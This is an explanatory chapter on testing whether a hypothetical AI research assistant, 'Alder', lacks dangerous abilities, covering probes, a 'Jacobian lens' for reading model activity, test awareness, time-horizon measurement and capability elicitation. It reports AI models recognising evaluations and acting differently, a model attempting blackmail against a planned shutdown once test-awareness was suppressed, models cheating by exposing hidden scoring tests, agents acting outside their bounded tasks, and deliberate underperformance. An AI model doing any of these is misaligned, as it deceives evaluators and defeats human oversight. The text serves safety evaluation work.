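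An evaluator can test for this by asking about the conclusion as well as the evidence. The company can also invent a fact, spread hints about it across the training documents, and see whether Alder infers the fact. If it does, the company should judge its filter by what the remaining documents imply together, which is much harder to check than what each one contains.

### Probes of internal activity

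A battery can only score what a model says. A probe examines its internal activity instead. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it produces a long list of numbers, h, for every word or piece of a word. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

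p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Suppose Alder refuses to discuss payments, and an evaluator wants to know whether it can still tell true statements about payment procedures from false ones. The evaluator runs 1,000 labelled statements through Alder, fits a probe by finding the weights w and constant b that best separate true from false, and tests it on statements about other procedures. If the probe is right 85 percent of the time, something in Alder's activity correlates with whether a statement is true.

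The probe may be detecting something other than knowledge. For example, the false statements might be longer or use stranger words. The evaluator should therefore train the same kind of classifier on the wording alone, and another on the internal activity of a model that has never read about payments. If these controls also reach 85 percent, the probe's result is not evidence of what Alder knows.

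If Alder's score is much higher than the controls' scores, Alder probably encodes the information but may not be able to use it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) points out that a probe can recover information that a model encodes but doesn't use. A positive result is therefore a reason to doubt a claim of ignorance and to try harder to elicit the answers.

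A negative result is weaker evidence, because it shows only that this kind of classifier, with these examples, found nothing at this layer. The information might be at another layer or in a form that a weighted sum can't detect, or the statements might not have activated it. Each probe also tests for a single concept chosen beforehand, so probes are of little use for finding knowledge that nobody suspected.

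### Checking what a model is thinking about

Hubinger's STEM AI proposal requires developers to make sure that the model considers nothing outside its permitted subjects. Probes can't provide this assurance, because nobody could train a separate one for everything outside mathematics, science and engineering. Gurnee and colleagues' method, the Jacobian lens, turns a model's activity at any layer into a ranked list of words, without needing a concept chosen in advance.

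At a model's last layer, a fixed matrix W converts the activity into a score for every word or word piece in the vocabulary, and these scores determine what the model writes next. Applying W directly to an earlier layer works less well, because different layers encode information differently. Gurnee and colleagues therefore measured how a small change in the activity at layer ℓ and position t affects the final layer, both at that position and at later ones, written t′. They averaged this effect over positions and over 1,000 samples of text:

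J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The result is one matrix, J_ℓ, for each layer ℓ. Multiplying the activity by J_ℓ, rescaling it and then applying W gives each word a score. The highest-scoring words are those that the activity would make the model more likely to output, now or later, on average across many contexts. Averaging separates the words the model could output from those it is about to output.

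The researchers applied this mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's general-purpose models, and could read many steps the model never wrote down. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" at the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers replaced the activity for "spider" with the activity for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, a swap produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time, so the words the lens shows are often part of the model's reasoning.

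In another experiment, the researchers told the model to copy a sentence about an old painting while working out 3² − 2 in its head. As it copied the sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven". A model can evidently write one thing while considering another, so a page of pure mathematics from a STEM AI doesn't show that the AI considered only mathematics.

Telling a model not to think about a subject is an unreliable way to prevent it. When told to ignore a subject, the models represented it internally less often than when told to think about it, but more often than when nobody mentioned it. A developer who tells an assistant not to think about its supervisors may therefore cause it to think about them.

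However, the lens can only show concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as two separate words. It also doesn't show how concepts relate, so if the list contains "person" and "trick", the developer can't tell whether the model is planning to trick someone or solving a puzzle about someone who was tricked. In roughly the first third of the layers the words are mostly noise, and even at later layers the researchers sometimes couldn't make sense of them.

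More seriously, some of a model's processing never appears in the lens. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares this to the human brain, which controls breathing without our noticing but lets us describe a plan to go shopping. The researchers gave the model text with lines of a fixed width and let it continue. It broke its lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When they asked for the length of a line, the model used the same information to answer correctly, and this time numbers did appear.

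At any moment, the readable part of the activity contains about 25 active words and accounts for no more than a tenth of the variation. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful habit might become so well practised that it no longer passes through the readable part. They don't claim that reading this part is enough for monitoring.

For STEM AI, a forbidden word in the lens is a useful warning, but the absence of forbidden words doesn't show that the model stayed inside its sandbox. The lens shows only what a particular prompt activates, so the model could have detailed knowledge of human weaknesses that none of the test prompts activated.

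Hubinger thinks developers would probably have to build such checks into training, so that deception never develops, instead of looking for it in the finished model. An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues gives this some support. They examined copies of an Anthropic model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, saved at different stages of training. When they gave it ordinary coding requests and made its reply begin with "I", words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the lens. A normal model showed essentially none of them. The words already appeared after the model had been trained on documents about cheating, before the reinforcement learning in which it practised cheating. Safety training later reduced them but did not remove them, even though the finished model's polite answers showed nothing wrong.

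### Knowledge of itself and of being tested

An assistant can know a lot about the world and still be unaware that it is an AI system on a company's server. The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues published in 2024, tests this kind of self-knowledge. It tests whether a model knows facts about itself, can predict its own behaviour, can recognise text that it wrote, can tell whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use, and can follow instructions that depend on knowing what it is. An evaluator could test the last of these abilities by telling Alder to begin its answer with the number of chips on its server.

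Most of these abilities matter because of what they would let Alder do, but the ability to recognise a test could also affect the evaluator's other results. Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts from both tests and real use and asked which were which. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. Models have improved a good deal since then, so an evaluator would have to repeat the experiment on the model being tested.

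Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests and deliberately fails those. If its true success rate is q, the evaluator will observe only (1 − r)q. An assistant that could break into 20 percent of practice networks but recognised 80 percent of them as tests would break into only 4 percent, just under Alder's ceiling.

The same calculation applies to the 59 consecutive failures that would otherwise establish Alder's 5 percent ceiling. If the model recognises a share r of the tests, the evaluator can conclude only that (1 − r)q is below 5 percent.

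| Share of tests that the model recognises and fails on purpose | Highest true success rate consistent with 59 failures |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 25% |
| 95% | 100% |

In the last row, the test is worthless. If the model recognises every test, its failures are not evidence of inability, however many there are, so more attempts would help only if the model didn't recognise some of them.

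This is a worst case, since a model may recognise a test and still do its best. Gurnee and colleagues examined whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour in one scenario. They put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in charge of a company's email, where it learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. The model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. If the runs were independent, an evaluator could normally conclude with 95 percent confidence that the model attempts blackmail in fewer than 1.7 percent of runs.

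The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the emails, and in 71 percent of the runs the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. The researchers then suppressed the activity for about 30 such words, including "scenario", "simulation" and "benchmark". With that activity suppressed, the model mentioned a test in 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or 7 percent.

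In the great majority of those runs the model still refused, usually on the ground that blackmail is wrong, so recognising the test was only one reason for its good behaviour. The experiment also tested what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, and suppressing that many concepts might have affected more than the model's suspicion. But an evaluator who saw only the first 180 runs would have been confident of a figure that was too low by a factor of at least four.

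The lens could similarly help with capability tests. If "test" and "fake" appear while Alder is failing to break into a practice network, the evaluator should give that failure less weight. If they don't appear, Alder may still have recognised the test without the lens detecting it.

### Both batteries applied to Alder

The evaluator writes 200 questions without answer choices on each of five subjects and asks Alder each question three times. The first time, Alder has only the question. Before the second time, it is trained on 500 questions and answers about the same subject that don't contain the tested facts. The third time, it can read documents that contain the answers. The table uses invented data to show the percentage of questions Alder answers correctly.

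| Subject | Question only | After 500 examples on other facts | With documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability methods | 91 | 92 | 97 |
| How AI companies test models | 85 | 87 | 96 |
| Breaking into computer networks | 12 | 55 | 78 |
| How organisations approve payments and access | 34 | 38 | 90 |
| Alder's own servers and supervisors | 1 | 1 | 94 |

Alder's work requires the first two subjects. Its score on breaking into networks rises by 43 points, although the examples taught it none of the tested facts. It must have already learned most of them or been able to infer them. This helps explain the earlier result, where 500 worked examples raised Alder's success rate on practice networks from 4 to 21 percent. The examples probably drew on knowledge from pre-training. To remove this knowledge, the company will have to filter security texts out of the pre-training data and retrain from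 scratch, as O'Brien and colleagues did with virology. Filtering would also remove some ordinary programming advice, because much writing about secure software explains how attacks work.

Alder answers about a third of the questions on payments and access correctly, and the examples barely change that. A filter would be less practical here because Alder could have learned these facts from any novel or news report set in an office.

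Alder's ignorance of its own servers and supervisors seems real, because it reveals nothing about them when retrained or asked directly. But this is also the easiest gap for Alder to fill, because it runs commands on a server, and a few ordinary ones will show the machine's name, its chips and the folders that Alder can reach. The evaluator therefore has to ask Alder the same questions inside its normal software, with its normal permissions. The company can keep the weights on a machine that Alder can't reach, but that limits Alder's access and doesn't depend on what Alder knows.

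The second battery tests what Alder knows about itself. Reviewing each item shows how much of that knowledge the company could leave out without making Alder useless.

| What Alder might know | Could the company exclude it? |
|---|---|
| The names and habits of its supervisors | Mostly, by removing them from prompts, code comments and shared folders |
| Where the company stores Alder's weights | Yes, if nothing on Alder's server mentions it |
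| The tests that the evaluator plans to use | Yes, by writing new ones and keeping them out of the training data |
| That Alder is itself a language model | Not reliably, because Alder could infer it |
| How developers train and modify language models | No, because Alder does this in its experiments |
| How evaluators build tests, and how models react to them | Only by giving up Alder's work on evaluations |

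The company can exclude particular facts about one system in one place, but not general facts about language models, which are the subject of Alder's research. Alder reads that language models take in text and produce text, that companies use them to run experiments, and that the models often don't know which model they are. Alder would need only one step of inference to apply this to itself, fewer than it would need to work out the name of a city from a list of distances.

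Training Alder only on text from before a certain year wouldn't solve this either. An early enough cutoff would remove everything about modern language models, including the methods that Alder uses. The company would then have to give Alder documents describing those methods, which would also restore most of what it had tried to remove.

Alder's subject also makes its internal activity harder to interpret. "Deception" or "benchmark" in the lens would be a reason to look more closely at a model that answers customers' questions, but Alder uses these words every day. Suppressing such words, as Gurnee and colleagues did in the blackmail scenario, would interfere with Alder's job, since their list included "experiment", "testing" and "simulation". An evaluator could instead compare Alder's lens readings during a capability test with those from ordinary work of the same kind, and look for words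 that appear only in the test.

Knowledge of evaluations undermines the rest of the evidence more than any other kind of knowledge. People who write tests learn what makes a test look artificial because they have to remove those signs, and Alder would learn this too. Alder would know less about tests if the company limited it to interpretability, but interpretability papers also describe them. For example, Gurnee and colleagues explain how a model recognised an evaluation and which words gave it away.

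The evaluator can easily test the required skills with past jobs from the company's records. Alder's real work consists of experiments on small models, so these tests would not look unusual. Tests of the excluded skills are harder to disguise, because people would not normally ask an interpretability assistant to break into a network or persuade a stranger. Alder is therefore most likely to recognise the tests on which the inability argument depends.

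The evaluator could hide such a test inside an ordinary job, for example by leaving an administrator's password in a file that Alder has to read during an experiment. If Alder uses the password to get into another machine, the evaluator learns that it was both able and willing to do so. If it doesn't, the evaluator can't tell whether Alder was unable to use the password or chose not to.

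## Testing whether the assistant can act on its own over long tasks

Even if Alder had a password, copying its weights to another computer would require it to log in, find the right files, move them, start them running and fix any problems along the way. This takes agentic skill, the ability to pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and recovering from errors. All three of Alder's threat paths require this skill because they involve long-range planning. Alder also needs it for research, so the company hopes to show that Alder can handle long tasks in research but only short ones elsewhere.

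### Breadth and agency

A system can have broad knowledge and little agentic skill, or the reverse. A chatbot that answers questions about law, chemistry and medieval history may be unable to finish an afternoon's work in any of them. A robot vacuum cleaner works unattended for an hour, mapping the rooms and backing out of corners, but it can only clean floors.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree, depending on three factors. Intelligence covers knowledge and reasoning. Affordances are the actions open to a system, which limit how much it can change the world. Goal-directedness is how far its behaviour serves some outcome. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but can't move, may be very intelligent but has no affordances.

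Their proposed Scientist AI would have a lot of intelligence and as little as possible of the other two. One part of it generates theories to explain its data, and another part answers questions with probabilities. Its training would not depend on how its answers affect the world. Hubinger's STEM AI is safe only if it knows nothing about people, whereas a Scientist AI could know about anything. Bengio and colleagues even want it to understand deceptive agents well enough to predict their behavior.

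They accept that someone could turn such a system into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer, and feeding back what happened. A short program could run that loop. So an evaluator who has only seen a model answer questions can't conclude that it is unable to act. Affordances depend even less on the model, because the developer grants them. They are also hard to reduce to zero, since a system on a sealed computer can still influence the people who read its output.

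Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, divide agency more finely, into five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time. They collect separate measures for each. One is an index of tool use that adds a point for the best use of a tool, subtracts a point for misuse and half a point for ignoring a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. If an assistant has ten opportunities, uses the right tool six times, misuses a tool twice and overlooks a better one twice, it scores (6 − 2 − 1)/10 = 0.3. Measures like this help explain why an assistant failed, but an evaluator has to give it long tasks to find out whether it can finish them.

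### From human times to a fitted curve

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's agentic skill by its time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled human. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task's length is two hours, the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results.

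METR then gives the model tools and runs it six times on each task. Human reviewers check any run that looks like cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve for the probability of success on a task that takes people time t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of failure by e^β.

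Suppose a model completes 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 at half an hour and 1 to 4 at eight hours. The odds fall sixteenfold as task length doubles four times, so on average they halve with each doubling.

| Human time | Odds of success | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
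| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The model's 50 percent horizon is two hours and its 80 percent horizon is half an hour. Its β is about 0.69, slightly above the average of roughly 0.6 on METR's own tasks.

A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do by how long they take people. The model itself usually finishes several times faster. The human times come from people new to the project, who take longer than an experienced employee would. A long task also has to be a single connected piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one.

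The formula shows a problem with Alder's specification, which requires Alder to finish half of its 16-hour projects but fewer than 1 percent of its month-long projects (160 hours). If each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, an assistant with a 16-hour horizon has odds of 1 to 10 on a 160-hour project, so it would finish 9 percent of them. To stay below 1 percent, its odds would have to fall about fourfold with each doubling, compared with 1.8-fold at METR's average slope.

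An exponential curve gives a much more reassuring estimate. Toby Ord points out that if a long task is a chain of equally risky steps, the chance of success should fall exponentially with the task's length, as p = 2^(−t/h), where t is the length and h is the horizon. An assistant with a 16-hour horizon would then finish only 0.1 percent of month-long projects. The two curves are hard to tell apart near the horizon. At twice the horizon, the exponential curve predicts 25 percent success and the other predicts 33 percent. Only tests on much longer projects would show which is right for Alder, and those tests cost the most.

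### The newest values and the problem of cheating

METR's tasks are now nearly too easy to measure frontier models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimate of the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, as 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left too few failures to estimate its upper limit precisely. METR (2026) had acknowledged in January that even its enlarged set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. In May it added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is below 16 hours, but it supports only a rough conclusion, such as that the model's horizon on this kind of task is probably longer than half a working day.

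When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended mostly on how METR scored cheating. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had run with the same basic agent software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to score it. METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the attempts gave 71 hours, but with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because METR then had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

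METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on other benchmark scores and the general trend. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

An evaluator testing Alder should score cheating differently for required and excluded skills. For required skills, cheating should count as failure, because a faked experiment is useless to the company. For excluded skills, that rule could make Alder look safer than it is, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. The evaluator should at least calculate the horizon twice, counting cheating as failure and then as success, and use the higher figure in the inability argument. If Alder gets at a hidden test by finding a hole in the software around it, the evaluator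 should also include that in the results for computer intrusion, whatever the task was meant to measure.

### Horizons in other fields

These figures all concern technical work on a computer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same idea to nine existing benchmarks, using published scores instead of new experiments. In software, competition mathematics and science questions, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes, and horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter, which put them about two years behind, but they were growing at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

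The best horizons in most of these fields rose at about the same time, but a long horizon in software didn't imply a long one elsewhere. The second finding partly supports the company's hopes, since a model can evidently be much better at long tasks in one field than in another. The parallel growth is less encouraging, but like the correlations between benchmarks, it may have happened because developers improved everything at once. METR compared the best scores in each field over time, but didn't train a model in one field to measure the effect on its horizon in the others.

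The data are also rough. Several benchmarks had no human completion times, so METR estimated them. Where it had only an overall score, it assumed a slope of 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would give that score. This method can produce large errors. Most of the fields are also ones that AI is relatively good at. METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks hardly test.

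For some tasks a time horizon has no useful meaning. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, answered 81.7 percent of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67.4 percent about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from this gives a horizon of over 1,000 minutes, but a question about a long video may need only a few moments of it, so length is a poor measure of difficulty. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main comparison if, for most models, doubling the task length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. Persuasion might well fall below that threshold. A skilled person may take anywhere from two minutes to two days to persuade a colleague, depending as much on the colleague as on the difficulty of the argument. Evaluators would do better to report success rates for persuasion.

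### Research tasks without a score

Chen and colleagues' agents worked for up to two days, but they got a score after every short training run, so they rarely had to go far without learning whether they were on the right track. The evaluator did most of the judging, but the agents still had to write working code, learn from each score and choose what to try next without repeating themselves. This took persistence, memory and the ability to recover from failed attempts. By METR's rule, many short tasks in a row don't make a long one, although this work was more connected than a thousand separate mathematics problems would be, because the agents carried lessons from one attempt to the next.

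In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested agents without a score to guide them. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. A second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar result. Open-ended research requires an agent to decide what would count as an answer, notice when a result doesn't support the claim, and abandon a line of work without a falling score to prompt it. Two papers are a very small sample, and the original authors are demanding judges, but engineering plainly wasn't what held the agents back.

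METR has since tested judgement more directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evaluations of skills that matter for speeding up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

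Designing evaluations is half of Alder's job, and these general-purpose models are bad at it, so a specialised assistant would have to do better than they do. The result is mildly reassuring about path 3, because an assistant with poor research judgement is less likely to find a better way to train large models. But Alder would have to acquire some research judgement to be useful at designing evaluations.

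Figures from inside AI companies also suggest that real work is harder than METR's tasks. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks that take four to eight hours. That would put the 50 percent horizon on this work at around two or three hours. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent in launching them and 25 percent in writing the code that serves finished models to users. Agentic skill evidently varies widely even within AI research, so an "in-field horizon" is an average over different kinds of tasks.

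Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such company data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates how long a task AI can do in real research. He has a point about ordinary work, which depends on context that METR deliberately removes. But the figures also differ in method, since OpenAI estimated its task lengths, whereas METR measured most of its own by paying people to do the tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar gap at Epoch AI. None of the six models, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's general index of capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

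The lower figures are riskier to use as evidence that an assistant can't complete long tasks on its own. Agents may fail at real work because they lack background that a user could supply. METR's clean tasks come closer to showing what a model can do when it has the information it needs.

An assistant also doesn't need a long horizon to be useful. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how Anthropic develops its models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the models were improving roughly twice as fast as a year earlier. AI caused most of the acceleration, largely because human researchers used models as assistants while remaining in control. This supports Leike's idea of giving an assistant small tasks and combining the results. It also means a short horizon wouldn't stop people from using Alder to train better AI.

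### Scores outside research

OSWorld tests whether a model can do simple jobs on an ordinary computer, such as changing a setting or editing a spreadsheet. In an older article, Epoch AI reported that people complete about 73 percent of the tasks, with a median time of under two minutes, while the best systems of the time completed a little over 40 percent. Yet those systems could do programming tasks that took people an hour. Models have improved since then, and an evaluator would now use OSWorld 2.0 and newer systems, but the old result is still a reason to interpret low scores carefully. METR notes that OSWorld's developers traced 75 percent of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. A model that chooses the right action but misses the button gets the same score as one that can't work out what to do, and better pointing software could quickly make the first model a capable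 agent.

Self-copying is one of the skills Alder must lack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tests the components of self-replication separately. Average scores on these tests rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years, but they don't show how often a model could complete the whole sequence. If copying took four steps and a model had an independent 60 percent chance of succeeding at each, it would complete all four 13 percent of the time. If it always failed one step, it would never complete the sequence, however well it did on the others. Even so, a general-purpose model with such scores is a poor starting point for an assistant with a ceiling of 1 percent. The evaluator would have to run the whole sequence in the mock data centre to find out how often Alder succeeds.

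### Goal-directedness

A model may fail a long task because it can't do it or because it doesn't fully use the abilities it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) separates these two causes. It tests a model on the parts of a task, predicts how well the model would do on the whole task if it fully used those abilities, and compares this with how well it does. The tasks require gathering information, applying mental effort and carrying out a plan.

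Suppose Alder finds the right file in 90 percent of attempts when that is its only task, and corrects a file it is given in 80 percent. If the two steps are independent, it should complete the whole job 72 percent of the time. If it completes only 36 percent, it is using half of its ability. It might be giving up early, checking too little or forgetting what it was asked to do.

Everitt and colleagues found that most of the models they tested were not fully goal-directed. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and was distinct from its performance. Prompts meant to motivate the models made only a moderate difference.

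Low goal-directedness is attractive in an assistant, and Bengio and colleagues want it. But it is a tendency, so it can't support an inability argument. In the example, Alder's score of 36 percent is half of what it could do, and further training that rewards finished jobs might recover the rest. If an assistant scores much higher on the parts of a task than on the whole in one of the excluded skills, the evaluator should base the safety argument on the scores for the parts.

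### A battery for Alder

To compare Alder's horizons inside and outside research, the evaluator needs tasks that differ in subject but as little as possible otherwise. For example, a two-hour research task in which the solver must find out why a small model's accuracy fell after an update could be paired with one about why a shop's takings fell after a price change. Both tasks supply the data in files, have one correct answer and require the solver to rule out several plausible explanations. If the shop task also required a mouse, or a person to judge the result, a difference in scores could come from that rather than from the subject.

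The evaluator chooses five task lengths (5 minutes, 20 minutes, 2 hours, 8 hours and 32 hours), with 20 pairs of tasks at each. People who are skilled in the relevant field but new to the project do every task to establish its length. Using three people per task would take about 5,100 hours, so the evaluator may have to accept estimates for some of the longest tasks. A separate set of tasks covers the excluded skills, with results reported for each skill, because it is harder to find research tasks to pair with them.

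Alder does every task twice, once with only a basic loop for running commands and reading the output, and once with its full agent software, which adds a memory file, a place to keep its plan and automatic retries. The model Alder was trained from does the same tasks with the same software. Where a program can't judge the work properly, specialists score it without knowing which system produced it. All runs take place on isolated machines. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that agents given bounded evaluation tasks had acted on real systems outside those tasks.

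In the invented results, Alder with its full software has a horizon of 8 hours in research and 20 minutes outside it. The fitted curves, with odds that halve at each doubling, give these probabilities of success:

| Human time | Research | Outside research |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% | 80% |
| 20 minutes | 96% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 80% | 14% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4% |
| 32 hours | 20% | 1% |

### What a gap of 8 hours to 20 minutes means

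Alder isn't yet good enough at its job. With an 8-hour horizon, it would finish only a third of its 16-hour projects instead of the required half. The company will have to train it further and repeat the tests.

The gap of 24 to 1 is not strong evidence that Alder is narrow, because METR found a larger gap, 40- to 100-fold, between software and computer use in the general-purpose models of early 2025. To learn whether research training made Alder a specialist, the evaluator has to look at the starting model. If its horizons were 2 hours in research and 20 minutes outside, training lengthened the research horizon fourfold and left the other unchanged, as the company hoped. If they were 2 hours in research and 5 minutes outside, training lengthened both fourfold, which would mean that Alder became a better agent everywhere and that the gap existed before training.

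Part of the gap may also come from the agent software. Suppose that with only the basic loop, Alder's horizon is 2 hours in research and 15 minutes outside it, a gap of 8 to 1. The full software lengthens the horizon fourfold in research but only by a third outside it, probably because the company designed it for running experiments. Software that suited other work equally well might raise the outside horizon from 15 minutes to an hour without changing the model.

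The in-field result also makes it less likely that Alder fails outside research because it lacks agentic skill. Alder can debug an experiment for the equivalent of a working day, so it can evidently keep to a plan, use tools and recover from errors. It may instead lack knowledge of other fields. The evaluator can check by cutting the failed two-hour tasks into ten-minute pieces and giving Alder each piece separately. If Alder fails the pieces, it doesn't know enough about the subject. If it completes them but can't finish the whole task, its skill at long tasks is confined to research. Only the second result would reassure the company much, because Alder can fill gaps in its knowledge by reading, as it did with payments and access.

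The 20-minute figure is less precise than it looks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rises at a nearly constant rate elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If the same is true of Alder's tasks outside research, two versions of Alder that measure 5 and 20 minutes might hardly differ in ability. Reaching 8 hours would require a much larger improvement, but it might not take long. Newsroom America gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months, and at that rate a 20-minute horizon would pass 8 hours in about 18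 months.

A single outside horizon can also hide a long horizon in a field that matters. For example, horizons of 4 minutes in negotiation and 100 minutes in breaking into networks have a geometric mean of 20 minutes. The company's ceilings apply to separate skills, so the evaluator should report a horizon for each skill.

Even within one skill, a model with a low average success rate may do some tasks reliably. When METR examined GPT-5 on tasks close to its horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Alder's 4 percent on eight-hour tasks might mean that it almost always fails at every task, or that it can reliably do one task in 25. If that one task is breaking into a kind of network that many companies use, all of those companies are at risk despite the low average.

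## Making sure the tests have not missed an ability

Almost all the evidence that Alder is narrow comes from its failures. It failed to break into most practice networks, answer most questions about payments or finish most long tasks outside research. Failures are weaker evidence than successes. Breaking into a network once shows that Alder can do it, provided the evaluator confirms that nobody leaked the answer. If Alder fails, it may lack the skill, but it may also have had an unclear prompt, the wrong tools or too few attempts. A model might also underperform on purpose.

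*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting and possessing a capability. A model exhibits a capability if it does well on typical examples of a task. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do well, and a prompt that supplies the skill itself doesn't count as reasonable. For example, the prompt can tell a model to translate like a professional, but it can't include a French-English dictionary. By this definition, it is very hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because an untried prompt might work better.

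*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI, argues that a capability claim describes only a test setup unless it explains how the evaluator tried to elicit the capability. So "Alder broke into 4 percent of practice networks" means little unless the evaluator also reports the prompts, tools and limits Alder had.

### Prompts, examples and repeated attempts

Evaluators usually begin elicitation with the easiest methods, such as better prompts and a few solved examples. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compared such methods by their compute-equivalent gain. If a technique lets a model trained with computing power C perform as well as an unaided model trained with C′, its gain is C′/C. The table gives some of their estimates.

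| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests | 5 to 50 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 |
| Writing 100 solutions and submitting the one a verifier rates highest | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 1 |
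| Agent software | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | About 80 |

The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single one. The figures are also mostly out of date. Developers have since trained models to reason at length, so asking for step-by-step reasoning probably adds less than it did in 2023.

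Trying many prompts can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose Alder's true success rate is 4 percent whatever the prompt, and the evaluator tries each of 20 prompts on 50 practice networks. There is about a 63 percent chance that at least one prompt will score 10 percent or more by luck. The evaluator should therefore choose a prompt using one set of tasks and report its score on another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) advises outside evaluators to record every change they make to a test, why they made it and how it affected the results.

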